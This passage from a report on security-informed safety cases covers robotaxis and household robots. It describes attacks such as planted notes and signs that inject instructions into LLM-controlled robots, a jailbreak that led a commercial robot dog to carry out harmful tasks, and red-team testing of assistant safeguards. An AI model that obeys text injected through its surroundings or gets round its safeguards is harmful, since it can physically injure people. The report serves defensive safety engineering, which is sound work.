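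*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only simulated tests for two attacks, one that injects instructions into navigation agents and one that places harmful prompts in a robot's surroundings. It lists both simulated and physical tests for patches that redirect a model's step-by-step reasoning, and tests on a real robot for false signals sent to a robot's sensors. Several teams have already moved from images to hardware, so the evidence on robots is ahead of the early stop-sign research in that respect. But the hardware is mostly in laboratories, and the success rates could fall sharply on finished products, as they did for stickers on production cars.

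### Owners, users and visitors

A passenger in a driverless taxi can choose a destination but can't tell the car to drive on the pavement. A general-purpose robot takes orders from the people around it, so the same sentence can be a reasonable request from one person and an attack from another. "Unlock the back door" is an ordinary request from a resident, but it may be part of an attempted burglary if a stranger shouts it through the letterbox.

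In a home, visitors are the nearest equivalent to the person who tapes a road sign. A guest may leave the robot a note as a joke, and a child may test whether it will throw a plate. An attacker doesn't even have to enter the home. In 2017 an American television advertisement for Burger King deliberately triggered Google's smart speakers by asking about a hamburger, until Google blocked the phrase. The speakers only read out a description of the hamburger, but a robot that acted on a broadcast command could cause physical harm. An attacker could also send text to many homes on parcel labels or leaflets, so the front door offers less protection than one might expect.

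Users can try to get round a robot's restrictions by talking to it. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania found wordings that made a commercial robot dog, controlled through a language model, carry out harmful tasks, such as delivering a bomb. Because the attack used only conversation, passwords and encryption would not have stopped an authorised user from trying it.

Owners are the hardest case because they have unlimited time with the robot and may have administrative rights over it. The person a robot can hurt may also not be its owner. An abusive partner could tell it to block a door, and a relative who bought it for an elderly parent could use its cameras to watch her. Giving the owner complete authority leaves the resident with no protection, but if the maker gives the resident a veto, it must decide what the robot should do when a resident with dementia refuses her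 medicine. Robotaxi companies avoid most of these conflicts because they own the cars.

Workplaces have fewer strangers, but some people there still have reasons to interfere with a robot or misuse it. A warehouse worker who fears losing their job to the robot sees it every day and knows its routes. The employer may want it to work faster than its safety limits allow. The safety case for a general-purpose robot therefore has to specify whom the robot obeys, and for which tasks, before it can define who counts as an attacker.

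### Robots that can't simply stop

A two-legged robot that loses power may fall over, whereas a taxi that stops in a bad place stays upright, though it can block a fire engine. ISO/CD 25785-1, a committee draft titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Such a robot needs sensors, software and motors even to stand still, so an attacker who can trigger a power cut can make it fall on somebody.

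A robot on a wide wheeled base won't topple when it stops, but stopping may still be dangerous if it is holding something. If it freezes with a pan of oil over the hob, the oil keeps heating, and if it opens its gripper, the pan drops. If it has lifted a resident halfway out of her chair, holding still leaves her in an awkward position and letting go drops her. The right response depends on what the robot was doing, whereas a robotaxi mostly has to choose where to stop.

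The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), addresses part of this problem. It requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". A machine must also not drop or throw a piece it is holding, even when the power fails. For a normal stop, the regulation requires the machine to cut power to the motors concerned once the dangerous movement has ended, but a robot that needs those motors to stay upright could fall. The regulation also allows another kind of stop that keeps the power on, provided the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. A balancing robot would need to use that option, and its maker would have to show that an attacker can't easily interrupt it.

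### What the robot standards cover

ISO 10218, the main standard for factory robots, was revised in 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers robots in workplaces "where the public is excluded" and the people allowed in are working adults. It does not cover consumer products or service robots that the public can approach. Like a driverless taxi's operational design domain, this boundary keeps many attackers away, but it does not keep out a disgruntled employee.

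The 2025 edition adds requirements on cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". A contributor to ELE Times, an electronics magazine, reports that makers must now carry out a cybersecurity risk assessment and that the standard refers them to IEC TS 63074, which relies on the IEC 62443 series on industrial security. A team that follows those documents will consider networks and access to controllers but may overlook a printed patch on a shelf, for the same reason that a car company's security team may overlook a road sign.

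ISO 13482 covers robots that provide services to people, and is the closest match to the robot in the flat. The current edition dates from 2014. By June 2026, a replacement had reached the final approval phase, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. The earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), adds a clause on cybersecurity and data privacy, with measures for managing access rights, and a heading on protection against unauthorised use. Other parts cover autonomous decisions and instability during travel, while carrying loads and after a collision.

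These additions best suit intrusion and unauthorised commands. A stranger who picks up the robot's remote control is an unauthorised user, but one who leaves a note on the counter may not count as using the robot at all. A maker could analyse misleading notes and patches under the draft's headings on environmental conditions and sensing, but no heading mentions deliberate manipulation of the surroundings. An assessor shouldn't treat conformity with the standard as evidence that the maker tested for such manipulation unless the safety case also contains the tests.

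The committee draft for balancing robots applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it covers hazards from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO proposed the project because ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industry. A maker of a two-legged household robot would have to use ISO 13482 instead. The draft could still be a useful source of methods for controlling falls, though its summary doesn't mention malicious acts.

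### European law on malicious acts

The EU's Machinery Regulation refers to malicious people more clearly than ISO 21448 or the summaries of the UN driving rules do. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, outside influences that include "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". This wording doesn't mention networks or software, so a notice telling a robot to pour boiling water on the floor could fall under it.

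A separate section of the regulation requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption", and requires the machine to record interventions in its software. This covers an intruder who replaces the robot's model. A printed notice leaves the software unchanged, so the maker would have to consult the requirement on malicious third parties instead.

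An owner who tricks their own robot isn't a third party in the ordinary sense, so the rules on misuse would have to apply. The regulation defines foreseeable misuse as use that the instructions don't intend but that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". Trying to talk a robot out of its restrictions is quite predictable by now. Unlike ISO 21448, the regulation doesn't exclude deliberate abuse from its definition, so a maker would struggle to justify ignoring such attempts.

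Another provision could help against hijacking. If a machine is designed to operate with some autonomy and its behaviour can evolve, its control system must not let it act "beyond its defined task and movement space". A cleaning robot that reads a notice and starts unlocking doors has broken this rule, whatever the author of the notice intended. But the provision offers little protection if the maker defines the task broadly, for example as "help around the house", because almost anything is within it. It is also debatable whether a model whose parameters stay fixed after sale counts as evolving.

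The regulation doesn't apply to cars covered by EU vehicle approval. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. Anyone assessing a household robot should therefore first check whether its maker has classified it as machinery or as an appliance, since that may determine whether the clause on malicious third parties applies.

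### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closest to naming the attacks in the laboratory experiments. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against adversarial examples, which would include a printed patch or a CHAI sign.

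However, the article doesn't apply directly to cars or, since July 2026, to machinery. The Act divides EU product laws into two lists. For products covered by the second list, Section B, most of the Act's requirements apply only once lawmakers have written equivalent ones into the product law. Cars have been in Section B from the start. In the recitals to the Act's 2026 amendments, the European Union says the laws for Section B products will incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course".

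*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* reproduces and summarises the amendment that moves machinery to Section B and requires the Commission to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation. The acts that add them must apply by 2 August 2028. Until harmonised standards for machinery exist, makers may use those written for the AI Act to show conformity. EUROGIP points out that the amendment's effect will depend on the wording of the future acts and on how far the Commission adapts the requirements to machines.

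The dates for products that remain directly under the Act have also moved. High-risk systems in the Act's own list of uses, such as recruitment, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A robot maker selling machinery in early 2027 will therefore have to consider malicious third parties under the Machinery Regulation, but will have no specific legal duty to address adversarial examples for another year and a half.

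Even then, the AI requirements will cover only systems that count as high-risk because they are a safety component or the product itself. A maker could add a simple separate controller that limits the robot's speed and force, call that controller the safety component, and argue that the large model that reads the notices is outside the requirements. That argument would be weak for a robot that handles boiling water, since limits on speed and force don't stop it from pouring the water in the wrong place.

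### What robot developers publish

Google DeepMind described a layered approach to safety when it released its Gemini Robotics models in March 2025. Conventional controllers handle collisions, contact forces and balance, while the AI model assesses whether an action is safe in context. To test these assessments, the company released a benchmark called ASIMOV, built partly from hospital records of injuries. It published an improved version that September alongside a newer model.

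The layers make sense for a robot under attack, because a notice can mislead the model without changing the controller's limit on force. The benchmark is less informative about attackers, because hospital records mostly describe accidents, such as a child swallowing a small object or someone slipping on a wet floor. A model that correctly identifies mixing two cleaning products as dangerous can still mix them if someone has swapped the labels. GPT-4o likewise followed the sign even though it had identified that its vehicle might crash.

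A model's benchmark results also can't replace a safety case for the robot that uses it. Google DeepMind provides its models to robot companies, which choose the arms, the sensors and where the robot will work. The model's developer knows most about how text can mislead the model, while the robot's maker knows what the robot will be holding when that happens. Unless the two companies agree on who will test how the finished robot responds to misleading notices, each may assume that the other has done it.

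### The case for carrying the assumption over

Home robots are slower and lighter than cars, so a maker can argue that the non-adversarial assumption matters less for them. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, and most indoor robots move at walking pace. A 60 kg robot moving at 1 metre per second has 30 joules of kinetic energy. A 2,000 kg taxi at 80 km/h has about 494,000 joules, more than 16,000 times as much. An attacker who steers the robot into someone can therefore do far less damage than one who steers the taxi into pedestrians.

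Attackers also have less opportunity to target a home robot than a driverless taxi, because most people who enter a flat are invited, while anybody can reach a road sign at night. A misleading note on a fridge affects one robot, rather than the hundreds of taxis that can pass a misleading sign. The resident may also be able to step away from the robot or switch it off.

These are good arguments for a small wheeled robot that picks up toys, and its maker could reasonably assume that nobody is trying to deceive the robot with less evidence than a taxi company needs. They are much weaker for a robot that cooks and lifts people. A 60 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres in a fall releases about 470 joules, nearly 16 times its kinetic energy when walking. Hot oil can burn someone however slowly the robot moves, and the elderly resident the family bought it to help may not be able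 to step away. A misleading message can also reach many homes at once, as the hamburger advertisement did.

The form of a safety case, with its claims, reasoning, evidence and written context, suits a robot as well as a car, but the assumptions carry over less well. Hawkins and colleagues already use an office robot to show why the context needs detail. A safety case only has to cover the uses the maker permits, even if the robot's model can attempt more, so a maker can regain some of the taxi's advantages by limiting what the robot may do. It could sell the robot for tidying and laundry first, then allow cooking once it has evidence about how the robot handles misleading labels.

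But those limits have to hold against the attacks. If the ban on cooking is only a sentence in the model's instructions, a written notice in the kitchen might override it. A separate controller that keeps the arm away from the hob is harder to override because it doesn't process text.

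## Defining the adversary and writing the safety claims

A robot maker has to decide which attackers it means before it can claim that a ban on cooking holds against attack. A teenager with a marker pen would try different things from an engineer who has bought the same robot to practise on. The taxi company has the same problem with its signs. One workable order is to describe the adversaries, rate their attacks, decide which attacks to leave to the government, and then write claims about the rest.

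### Step 1: Name the adversaries

Five classes cover most of the people who might interfere with a driverless taxi. The costs are guesses for the sake of the example.

| Class | Aim | Access | Knowledge | Cost | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prankster | Amusement, a video to post | The street | What other videos show | $20 and an evening | Tape on a speed sign |
| Protester | Publicity, stopping the service | The street, often in a group | How taxis react to people and cones | $100, shared | Cones on many bonnets at once |
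| Criminal | Robbery, a staged crash, extortion | The street, or a seat in the taxi | Learned by practice | A few thousand dollars, if it pays | A mirror that stops taxis at a quiet corner |
| Insider | Revenge or money | Maps, alerts and test results | Which signs have fooled the cars | Almost nothing | Dismissing an alert about a sign |
| State | Disruption or injury on a large scale | All of the above, in many cities | Teams of experts | Millions of dollars | Altered signs on hundreds of streets, with matching changes to the map |

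Each entry should be precise enough that the company could hire somebody who fits it to attempt the attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines people who might misuse an AI assistant this precisely. Its "novice" has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. Each entry should also include how persistent the adversary is. If the company assumed that a prankster gives up after one evening, it would exclude the man whom Denver police link to about 30 eggings.

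A safety case can easily underestimate how much an attacker knows. In the TIGARS project, Bloomfield and colleagues assumed that attackers of their self-driving golf cart would be sophisticated and have expert knowledge, because anyone could buy such a vehicle once it was on sale and practise on it. A robotaxi usually isn't for sale, but anyone can test an altered sign by booking rides past it and watching the speedometer. A household robot is easier to study than either, and its owner and the owner's relatives have much of the access that an insider has at a taxi company.

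In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) left attacker profiles out of a tool that analyses attacks on drones and similar systems, because security experts have to write profiles by hand and inaccurate ones can create a false sense of security. The tool relies instead on a public score that predicts how likely somebody is to exploit a known software flaw. The taxi company has no such score for attacks on road signs, so it still needs profiles. It can rely on them less if it rates each attack by what the attack requires, regardless of who carries it out.

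### Step 2: Rate the attacks

ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for rating how feasible an attack is. The most detailed adds up points for five factors. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the example values:

- Elapsed time runs from 0 points for a day or less to 19 for more than six months.
- Expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for several experts.
- Knowledge of the target runs from 0 for public information to 11 for strictly confidential information.
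- Window of opportunity runs from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access.
- Equipment runs from 0 for standard items to 9 for several kinds of custom-built equipment.

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table applies these values to three attacks on the taxi. The individual scores are judgements, and another analyst might choose different ones.

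| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape that turns 30 into 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, high |
| Computed stickers, first attacker | 17 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 31, very low |
| Computed stickers, copied from a website | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, high |
| Roadside laser, first attacker | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 34, very low |
| Roadside laser, built from a published design | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 21, low |

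The rating for tape is hard to dispute. Breier and Hou cite industry complaints that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently, and an analyst could argue that taping a sign on a busy street is difficult. That would raise the total from 1 to 10, but the rating would still be high.

The difficulty of the sticker attack depends on who carries it out. The first person to compute a pattern may need months, expert skills and details of the taxi's software, but somebody who downloads it needs only a printer. Breier and Hou found the same difference for attacks on car electronics. They recommend rating a known attack by how hard it is to copy, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade. If nobody has yet published stickers that fool this taxi, the company can base its rating on what the first attacker would need, but it should record what would change that rating.

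The other two example methods can give a very different answer for tape. One looks only at how the attacker reaches the target and rates a network attack high, an attack from an adjacent position medium, a local one low and a physical one very low. The other calculates an exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U,

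where V stands for the route of attack, C for its complexity, P for the privileges it requires and U for whether a user has to do something. For a physical attack V is 0.20, so even with the easiest values for everything else E is 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.91. Any score up to 1.05 counts as very low.

If the analyst calls tape a physical attack, both methods therefore give the cheapest attack in the table the lowest rating. For a severe impact, such as a child's death, the standard's example risk table then gives it a risk value of 2 out of 5, whereas a high rating would give it 5. None of the routes fits tape well. An analyst could object even to "physical" if it means touching the car, because the person with the tape never does. The taxi company should therefore use the five factors.

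The standard's factors can mislead if the analyst copies the conditions of a laboratory experiment. *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) uses them to rate published attacks on vehicle cameras. Of 14 attacks that alter the physical world, it rates six as low risk, three as medium and five as high. Stickers and printed images are rated low or medium, largely because the researchers who designed them needed expertise or inside knowledge of the target model. The attacks rated high use projectors, lasers and other lights, and two of them need only standard equipment and little skill. These ratings are reasonable for the experiments, but a company shouldn't apply the low rating for stickers to plain tape, which doesn't exploit a model.

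A company might also want to give its taxi credit for resisting an attack. Breier and Hou would give no credit for untested resistance. Where a serious attack on one unit could extend to others, they require test results that the assessing team can review, not just a description of the countermeasure. Their rule concerns hardware, but it also suits the sign attack because all the taxis run the same software. Until the company has tested the taxi's check of signs against its stored map, it should rate the tape attack as if that check didn't exist.

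### Step 3: Set the limit

No taxi company can defend its cars against an army, so each has to state a limit beyond which it relies on the government. The nuclear and aviation industries have drawn such limits in different ways.

Nuclear operators must protect their sites against a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers they must be able to defeat. The version the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 2007 included well-trained attackers willing to die, automatic weapons, help from an insider, a vehicle bomb and a cyberattack. The commission kept the finer details secret. It left defence against air attacks to the military and other agencies. A 1967 rule had already exempted plant owners from designing against attacks by enemies of the United States.

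The great advantage of a design basis threat is that an operator knows when it has done enough. Inspectors can stage mock attacks at the stated level, and the people who describe the threat can use intelligence reports that a power company never sees. But companies can also try to negotiate the description. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the commission had revised an earlier version. Staff had dropped some weapons from their proposals after the industry objected, which gave the impression that the threat depended on what companies could afford to defend against.

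The model also suits a few fenced sites with armed guards better than a fleet on public streets. A taxi company would probably have to write its own description of the attackers, and could hardly keep them away from road signs.

Aviation handles electronic attacks separately from physical ones. For electronic attacks, aircraft makers follow a security process, known as DO-326 in the United States and ED-202 in Europe, alongside the ordinary safety assessment. Safety engineers identify which failures would be catastrophic. Security engineers then work out whether somebody could cause those failures through unauthorised electronic interaction, and pass any new requirements back. Governments, airports and airlines deal with physical attacks, such as bombings and hijackings, though some aircraft design rules also address them, such as those for reinforced cockpit doors.

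A separate process lets specialists do the security work and update it when new attacks appear, without reopening the whole safety assessment. They also don't have to invent a failure rate for a human decision. But each team depends on the other to pass on the right information. Aviation's division would also work badly for the taped sign, because airport security checks won't catch a physical alteration to a road sign.

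For the taxi, a limit based on capability and scale makes more sense than one based on who the attacker is or which route they use. If a foreign agent puts tape on one sign, the taxi faces exactly what it would face from a prankster, so the company can't exclude the case because a state was behind it. A reasonable limit might be:

"The company handles any attack of high or medium feasibility on up to five streets at once, including attacks with help from one employee. It relies on the police and the national government to prevent larger campaigns and attacks that use military equipment."

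The number five gives an assessor something specific to challenge. The company should tell the police that it relies on them, but it should still decide what its taxis will do if an attack exceeds the limit. For example, if signs stop matching the map on 20 streets in one morning, the fleet could finish its current trips and take no new passengers.

### Step 4: Write the claims

A security-informed safety case is one whose author has checked every claim for ways an attacker could make it false. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud describe the method in four stages. The team sets out the existing claims, arguments and evidence, reviews how security affects each claim, looks for security controls that could support the claims, and checks how those controls affect the design before starting again.

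They try it on a skeleton case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. The original case argues that the pump works now and will keep working because its makers have planned for events such as component failures. The revised case adds claims that the hospital will detect malicious events and respond to them, that the device keeps information confidential, and that it doesn't help anyone attack it or other systems. Other claims keep their wording but need more support. For example, the claim that the delivered pump matches the one the evaluators tested is much harder to defend if somebody might have tampered with it on the way. Overall, security affects a significant portion of the case.

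The taxi's safety case changes in the same way. Its claim that the taxi keeps to the speed limit is based on sign-reading tests and a year of speed records. The tests included dirty signs but no forged ones. The speed records may be misleading if someone has altered a sign with tape. If the software compares the taxi's speed with the limit the camera read, the records will show a drive past the school at 80 as lawful.

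That problem with the records is a defeater, which is a recorded reason why a claim might fail. The idea comes from philosophy, and safety engineers distinguish three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. For example, a taxi drove at 80 past the taped sign last Tuesday.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as when the speed records used the camera's reading as the true limit.
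- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but breaks its link to the claim. The taxi may have read every test sign correctly, but nobody had altered those signs to deceive it.

Whoever writes the case then answers each defeater, changes the claim, or leaves the defeater open and admits the doubt. This suits security because attackers look for these weaknesses too, and listing them makes it less likely that attackers will find them first. The method can't show that the list is complete. A long list of easily answered defeaters can also make a weak case look thorough, so an assessor should add some that the company didn't choose.

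### Joining the safety and security analyses

Somebody still has to combine the two teams' findings, as Bloomfield and colleagues did in the TIGARS project with their joint hazard study. Besides the tampered lens, they noted that false data sent to the golf cart's planning software could make the cart drive into obstacles that its lidar had detected. The study was the fourth step in a seven-step process. In later steps, the team would have identified specific attack scenarios, ranked them by the capability required and the consequences, and checked whether the assumed threats were still appropriate. The team applied only the fourth step to the cart, so the project shows that a joint hazard study is practical but provides little evidence about the rest of the process.

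Attack-fault trees show accidental faults and attacks in one diagram. In an example by Pekaric and colleagues, a drone hits a person because a rotor is damaged or because it goes out of control. Lost messages are one cause of losing control, and below that event the tree shows the steps an attacker would take to flood the network. The taxi company could put "taxi exceeds the true limit" at the top, with a faded sign and a taped one as separate branches. It should be wary of adding probabilities to the attack branches because attack frequencies are so hard to forecast.

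HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for Britain's Department for Transport, keeps the safety and cybersecurity analyses separate and leaves malicious action to the second. It asks regulators to check how each affects the other at approval. If a safety measure depends on a system that somebody could attack, such as the link to a remote assistant, the maker has to protect that system. The safety measure also mustn't give attackers a new way in, as an emergency stop that anyone could trigger from the pavement would.

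HORIBA MIRA also proposes two safety case reports, one from the manufacturer about the vehicle and one from the operator about where it will run. The manufacturer records its assumptions about outside systems and gives the operator a safety and security manual, and the regulator confirms the assumptions when it approves the deployment. This would work well for signs, since the manufacturer could assume that somebody investigates a mismatch within half an hour and the operator would have to show that it has the staff to do so. But the cybersecurity proposals concentrate on connections and external systems, so the teams would have to add signs to the safety case themselves.

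In 2025 the Safety Critical Systems Club's working group noted that there was still little guidance on how to structure a combined safety and security argument, and published a framework for one. The framework builds on an approach that keeps the two disciplines separate but requires them to exchange information at set points. For a taxi company that already has a department for each, this is probably more realistic than merging them.

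### An argument for an altered speed sign

A claim that the taxi resists altered signs isn't enough, because some alteration will eventually work. The company also needs claims about detecting the attack, limiting the harm and recovering. Each claim has its own assumption, which an assessor can challenge without rejecting the whole argument. The figures are the invented ones from the risk calculation, and the company would have to produce the evidence.

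- Top claim: if somebody alters a speed sign on a street where the taxis run, the expected number of serious collisions before the danger is over is at most 0.1.
  - Resist: a taxi follows a falsely raised limit on fewer than 5% of passes, because it obeys the lower of the sign and the stored limit.
    - Evidence: closed-track drives past 60 differently altered signs, none of which the taxi followed.
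    - Assumption: nobody has changed the stored limit as well.
  - Detect: the first taxi to read a limit that differs from the map reports it, and a member of staff looks at the image within 30 minutes.
    - Evidence: unannounced drills with simulated mismatches.
    - Assumption: harmless mismatches, such as those from roadworks, don't swamp the staff.
  - Limit harm: if a taxi does follow a false limit, the chance of a serious collision on that pass is at most 5%, even on the most dangerous street.
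    - Evidence: pedestrian counts and simulated runs at the false speed.
    - Assumption: nobody is interfering with the taxi's detection of pedestrians at the same time.
  - Recover: no more than 20 taxis pass before somebody restores the sign or the company closes the street to its fleet.
    - Evidence: records from the same drills.
    - Assumption: the company can close the street to its taxis without waiting for the highway authority.

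Multiplication connects these claims. If the vehicle passes the sign twenty times, with a 5% chance of following it on each pass and a 5% chance of a serious collision when it does, the expected number of serious collisions is 20 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.05, half of what the top claim allows.

The argument has a serious undercutting defeater because the claims to resist and to detect attacks both depend on the stored map. If an insider changes the stored speed limit to 80 and an accomplice tapes the sign to match, every taxi speeds up and none reports a mismatch. Even if the company somehow closed the street after 20 passes, the expected number of collisions would be 20 × 1 × 0.05 = 1, ten times the allowance. The company's own limit includes attacks helped by one employee, so it can't leave this defeater open. It could log past sign readings on a system that the map team can't edit, and treat any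 increase in the speed limit outside a school as suspicious until two people have approved it.

Because the taxis obey the lower limit, a prankster can't make them speed up but can still slow them down by changing an 80 sign to a 30. Driving too slowly is usually safer than speeding, but on a fast road it could cause a rear-end collision, so the company needs a similar argument for falsely lowered limits.

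### An argument for a planted note

The household robot needs a different argument, because the danger is that it will obey text it should only read. For example, a visitor could leave a note on the fridge telling the robot to pour the kettle over the person in the armchair.

- Top claim: if somebody leaves a written instruction where the robot can read it, the robot doesn't injure anyone by carrying it out.
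  - Resist: the robot doesn't begin a dangerous action because of text it has read. A separate permission check allows it to handle hot liquids, blades, medicines or door locks only after a resident has asked for that action aloud, and the check receives no text from the camera.
    - Evidence: trials with notes in different words, languages and places, including wording that testers found by searching for what works.
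    - Assumption: the robot can distinguish a resident's voice from a recording or a television.
  - Detect: if text changes the robot's plan, the robot announces the change and waits for an answer.
    - Evidence: paired trials of the same task with and without a note.
    - Assumption: a resident is within earshot and able to judge the request.
  - Limit harm: whatever the AI model orders, a separate controller keeps hot liquids at least a metre from people and prevents the robot from tipping them except over a sink or a cup on the worktop.
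    - Evidence: tests in which engineers send harmful movement commands straight to the controller.
    - Assumption: the controller knows what the robot is holding and where people are.
  - Recover: the robot puts its load down on the nearest clear surface, deletes the instruction from its task list and asks a resident to remove the note.
    - Evidence: trials in which testers interrupt the robot while it carries full pans and jugs.
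    - Assumption: a clear surface is within reach, and no copy of the instruction remains in the robot's memory.

The assumption about the controller is the most doubtful. A jug of boiling water can look the same as a jug of cold water, so the maker would need a temperature sensor in the gripper or a rule that treats every full jug as hot. The detection claim is also weak, because if the family bought the robot for a parent with dementia, the person within earshot may agree to anything.

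Unlike the taxi's, the robot's top claim contains no number. The taxi company can count passes and send somebody to the sign, but the robot's maker doesn't know how long a note will stay on the fridge or how often the robot will look at it. The maker can report the result of the trials, but 60 different notes without a failure would again support only a 5% bound, which may be too weak for a task that involves boiling water.

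The argument also covers only instructions. If someone swaps the label on a bottle of bleach, the robot receives false information while it carries out a genuine request, so the permission check lets it continue. The maker would need another set of claims for that case.

### A safety case based on the attacker's effort

Developers of AI assistants face a related problem, because some users will try to get past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with large-scale harm. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues claims that a hypothetical assistant doesn't raise this risk above a set threshold. Three claims support it:

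- The only way the assistant could raise the risk that much is by helping novices along one identified route to harm.
- With its safeguards and response policies in place, the assistant keeps the risk from that route below the threshold.
- The developer will keep the safeguards in place and effective.

The evidence for the second claim comes from a red team, a group of people the developer pays to get past the safeguards. The team tries to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many it obtains and how long that takes. The developer measures some safeguards separately. During the main test, for instance, it adds the delay a ban would have caused to the recorded time instead of actually banning anyone's account.

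A model then turns effort into risk. In simplified form,

expected harm per year = a × D × (average chance that an attempt succeeds),

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The chance of success depends on how long a person works at it, and safeguards make the same progress take longer. To find the assistant's own contribution, the developer subtracts the harm it would expect if the assistant didn't exist.

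Suppose 100 people try each year, and anyone who persists for four weeks has a 10% chance of success. If half of them persist that long, about five succeed. If safeguards increase the time needed from four weeks to 16, and only 4% persist that long, the expected number falls to 0.4. These figures are invented, and Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

Their case also covers what happens when a safeguard fails. The red team keeps working after release, and the developer promises to correct the system within a month of a warning. In one simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold after somebody discovers a method that defeats every safeguard, so a month is fast enough.

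The method works poorly for the taped sign. The attack takes only about ten minutes, so the effort required deters hardly anyone, and the next taxi may arrive before the attacker has finished. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address harms that happen too quickly for the developer to respond. A taxi company therefore has to rely more on limiting harm and respond within minutes.

Measuring effort is more informative for computed stickers and planted notes. A robot maker could pay people to try to write notes that the robot obeys, and record how many hours each success takes. The result would hold only until somebody posted a working note online, the same problem as with the follower who downloads stickers.

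Guidance on choosing a red team is useful for any of these systems. Clymer and colleagues require red team members to be more competent on average than the attackers they stand in for, to have at least comparable resources, and to have no stake in the company. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the defences, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

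### Three ways the argument fails

Suppose the taxi company tests its cars first and writes the adversary description afterwards. The cars ignored crude marker-pen changes but followed neat black tape, so the company describes the adversary as "a casual vandal using a pen". Every claim in the safety case is now true, but the tape can still make a taxi drive at 80 past the school. An assessor can catch this by asking when the company wrote the description and who approved it, and by checking it against real incidents. Clymer and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by stating separately that only novices matter, a claim the developer has to support with expert assessment. A taxi company that considers only casual vandals should have to justify that choice in the same way.

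Another company's "Security" entry might say only, "See the Cybersecurity Management Plan, which an approved auditor has certified." A plan describes what people intend to do. It contains no statement about altered signs that a test could disprove. Even the cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, requires more than this. According to slides by Mackay (2021), its cybersecurity case has to give a defensible rationale that an item is secure enough "for a specific application in a specific environment". To repair the entry, the company should write the claim, such as the one about 20 passes, and then cite the part of the plan that supports it. If no part does, the company has found a gap.

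In the last failure, the safety and security teams each assign the altered sign to the other. The safety team logs it as "transferred to security" and the security team logs it as "transferred to safety", so each log looks complete to its own auditor. British government guidance, *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors* (2025), recommends that teams escalate requirements that fall outside their scope and trace requirements consistently. In the taxi company, both entries would go to a manager with authority over the two teams. An assessor can check for this failure by matching every entry marked "transferred" in one log to its counterpart in the other.

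## Testing the claims and responding to a suspected attack

The taxi company's evidence that its cars resist altered speed signs comes from 60 signs that its own engineers designed. A prankster who has watched the taxis ignore one design will try another. The company also needs evidence about attackers who adjust to its defences, and a plan for when one succeeds.

### Attackers who know the defence

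In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. *FlyTrap* (2025) shows how much this knowledge can matter for drones that follow a person by camera. The attacker carries an umbrella with a printed pattern, and the tracking software locks onto a smaller and smaller part of it. Because the target seems to shrink, the drone flies closer, until the attacker can catch it in a net or knock it down. A defence called PercepGuard checks whether the tracked shape moves as a pedestrian would. It raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases with the first pattern, but only 2.8% after the researchers redesigned the pattern to pass the check. The redesigned pattern was, on average, no less effective against the trackers.

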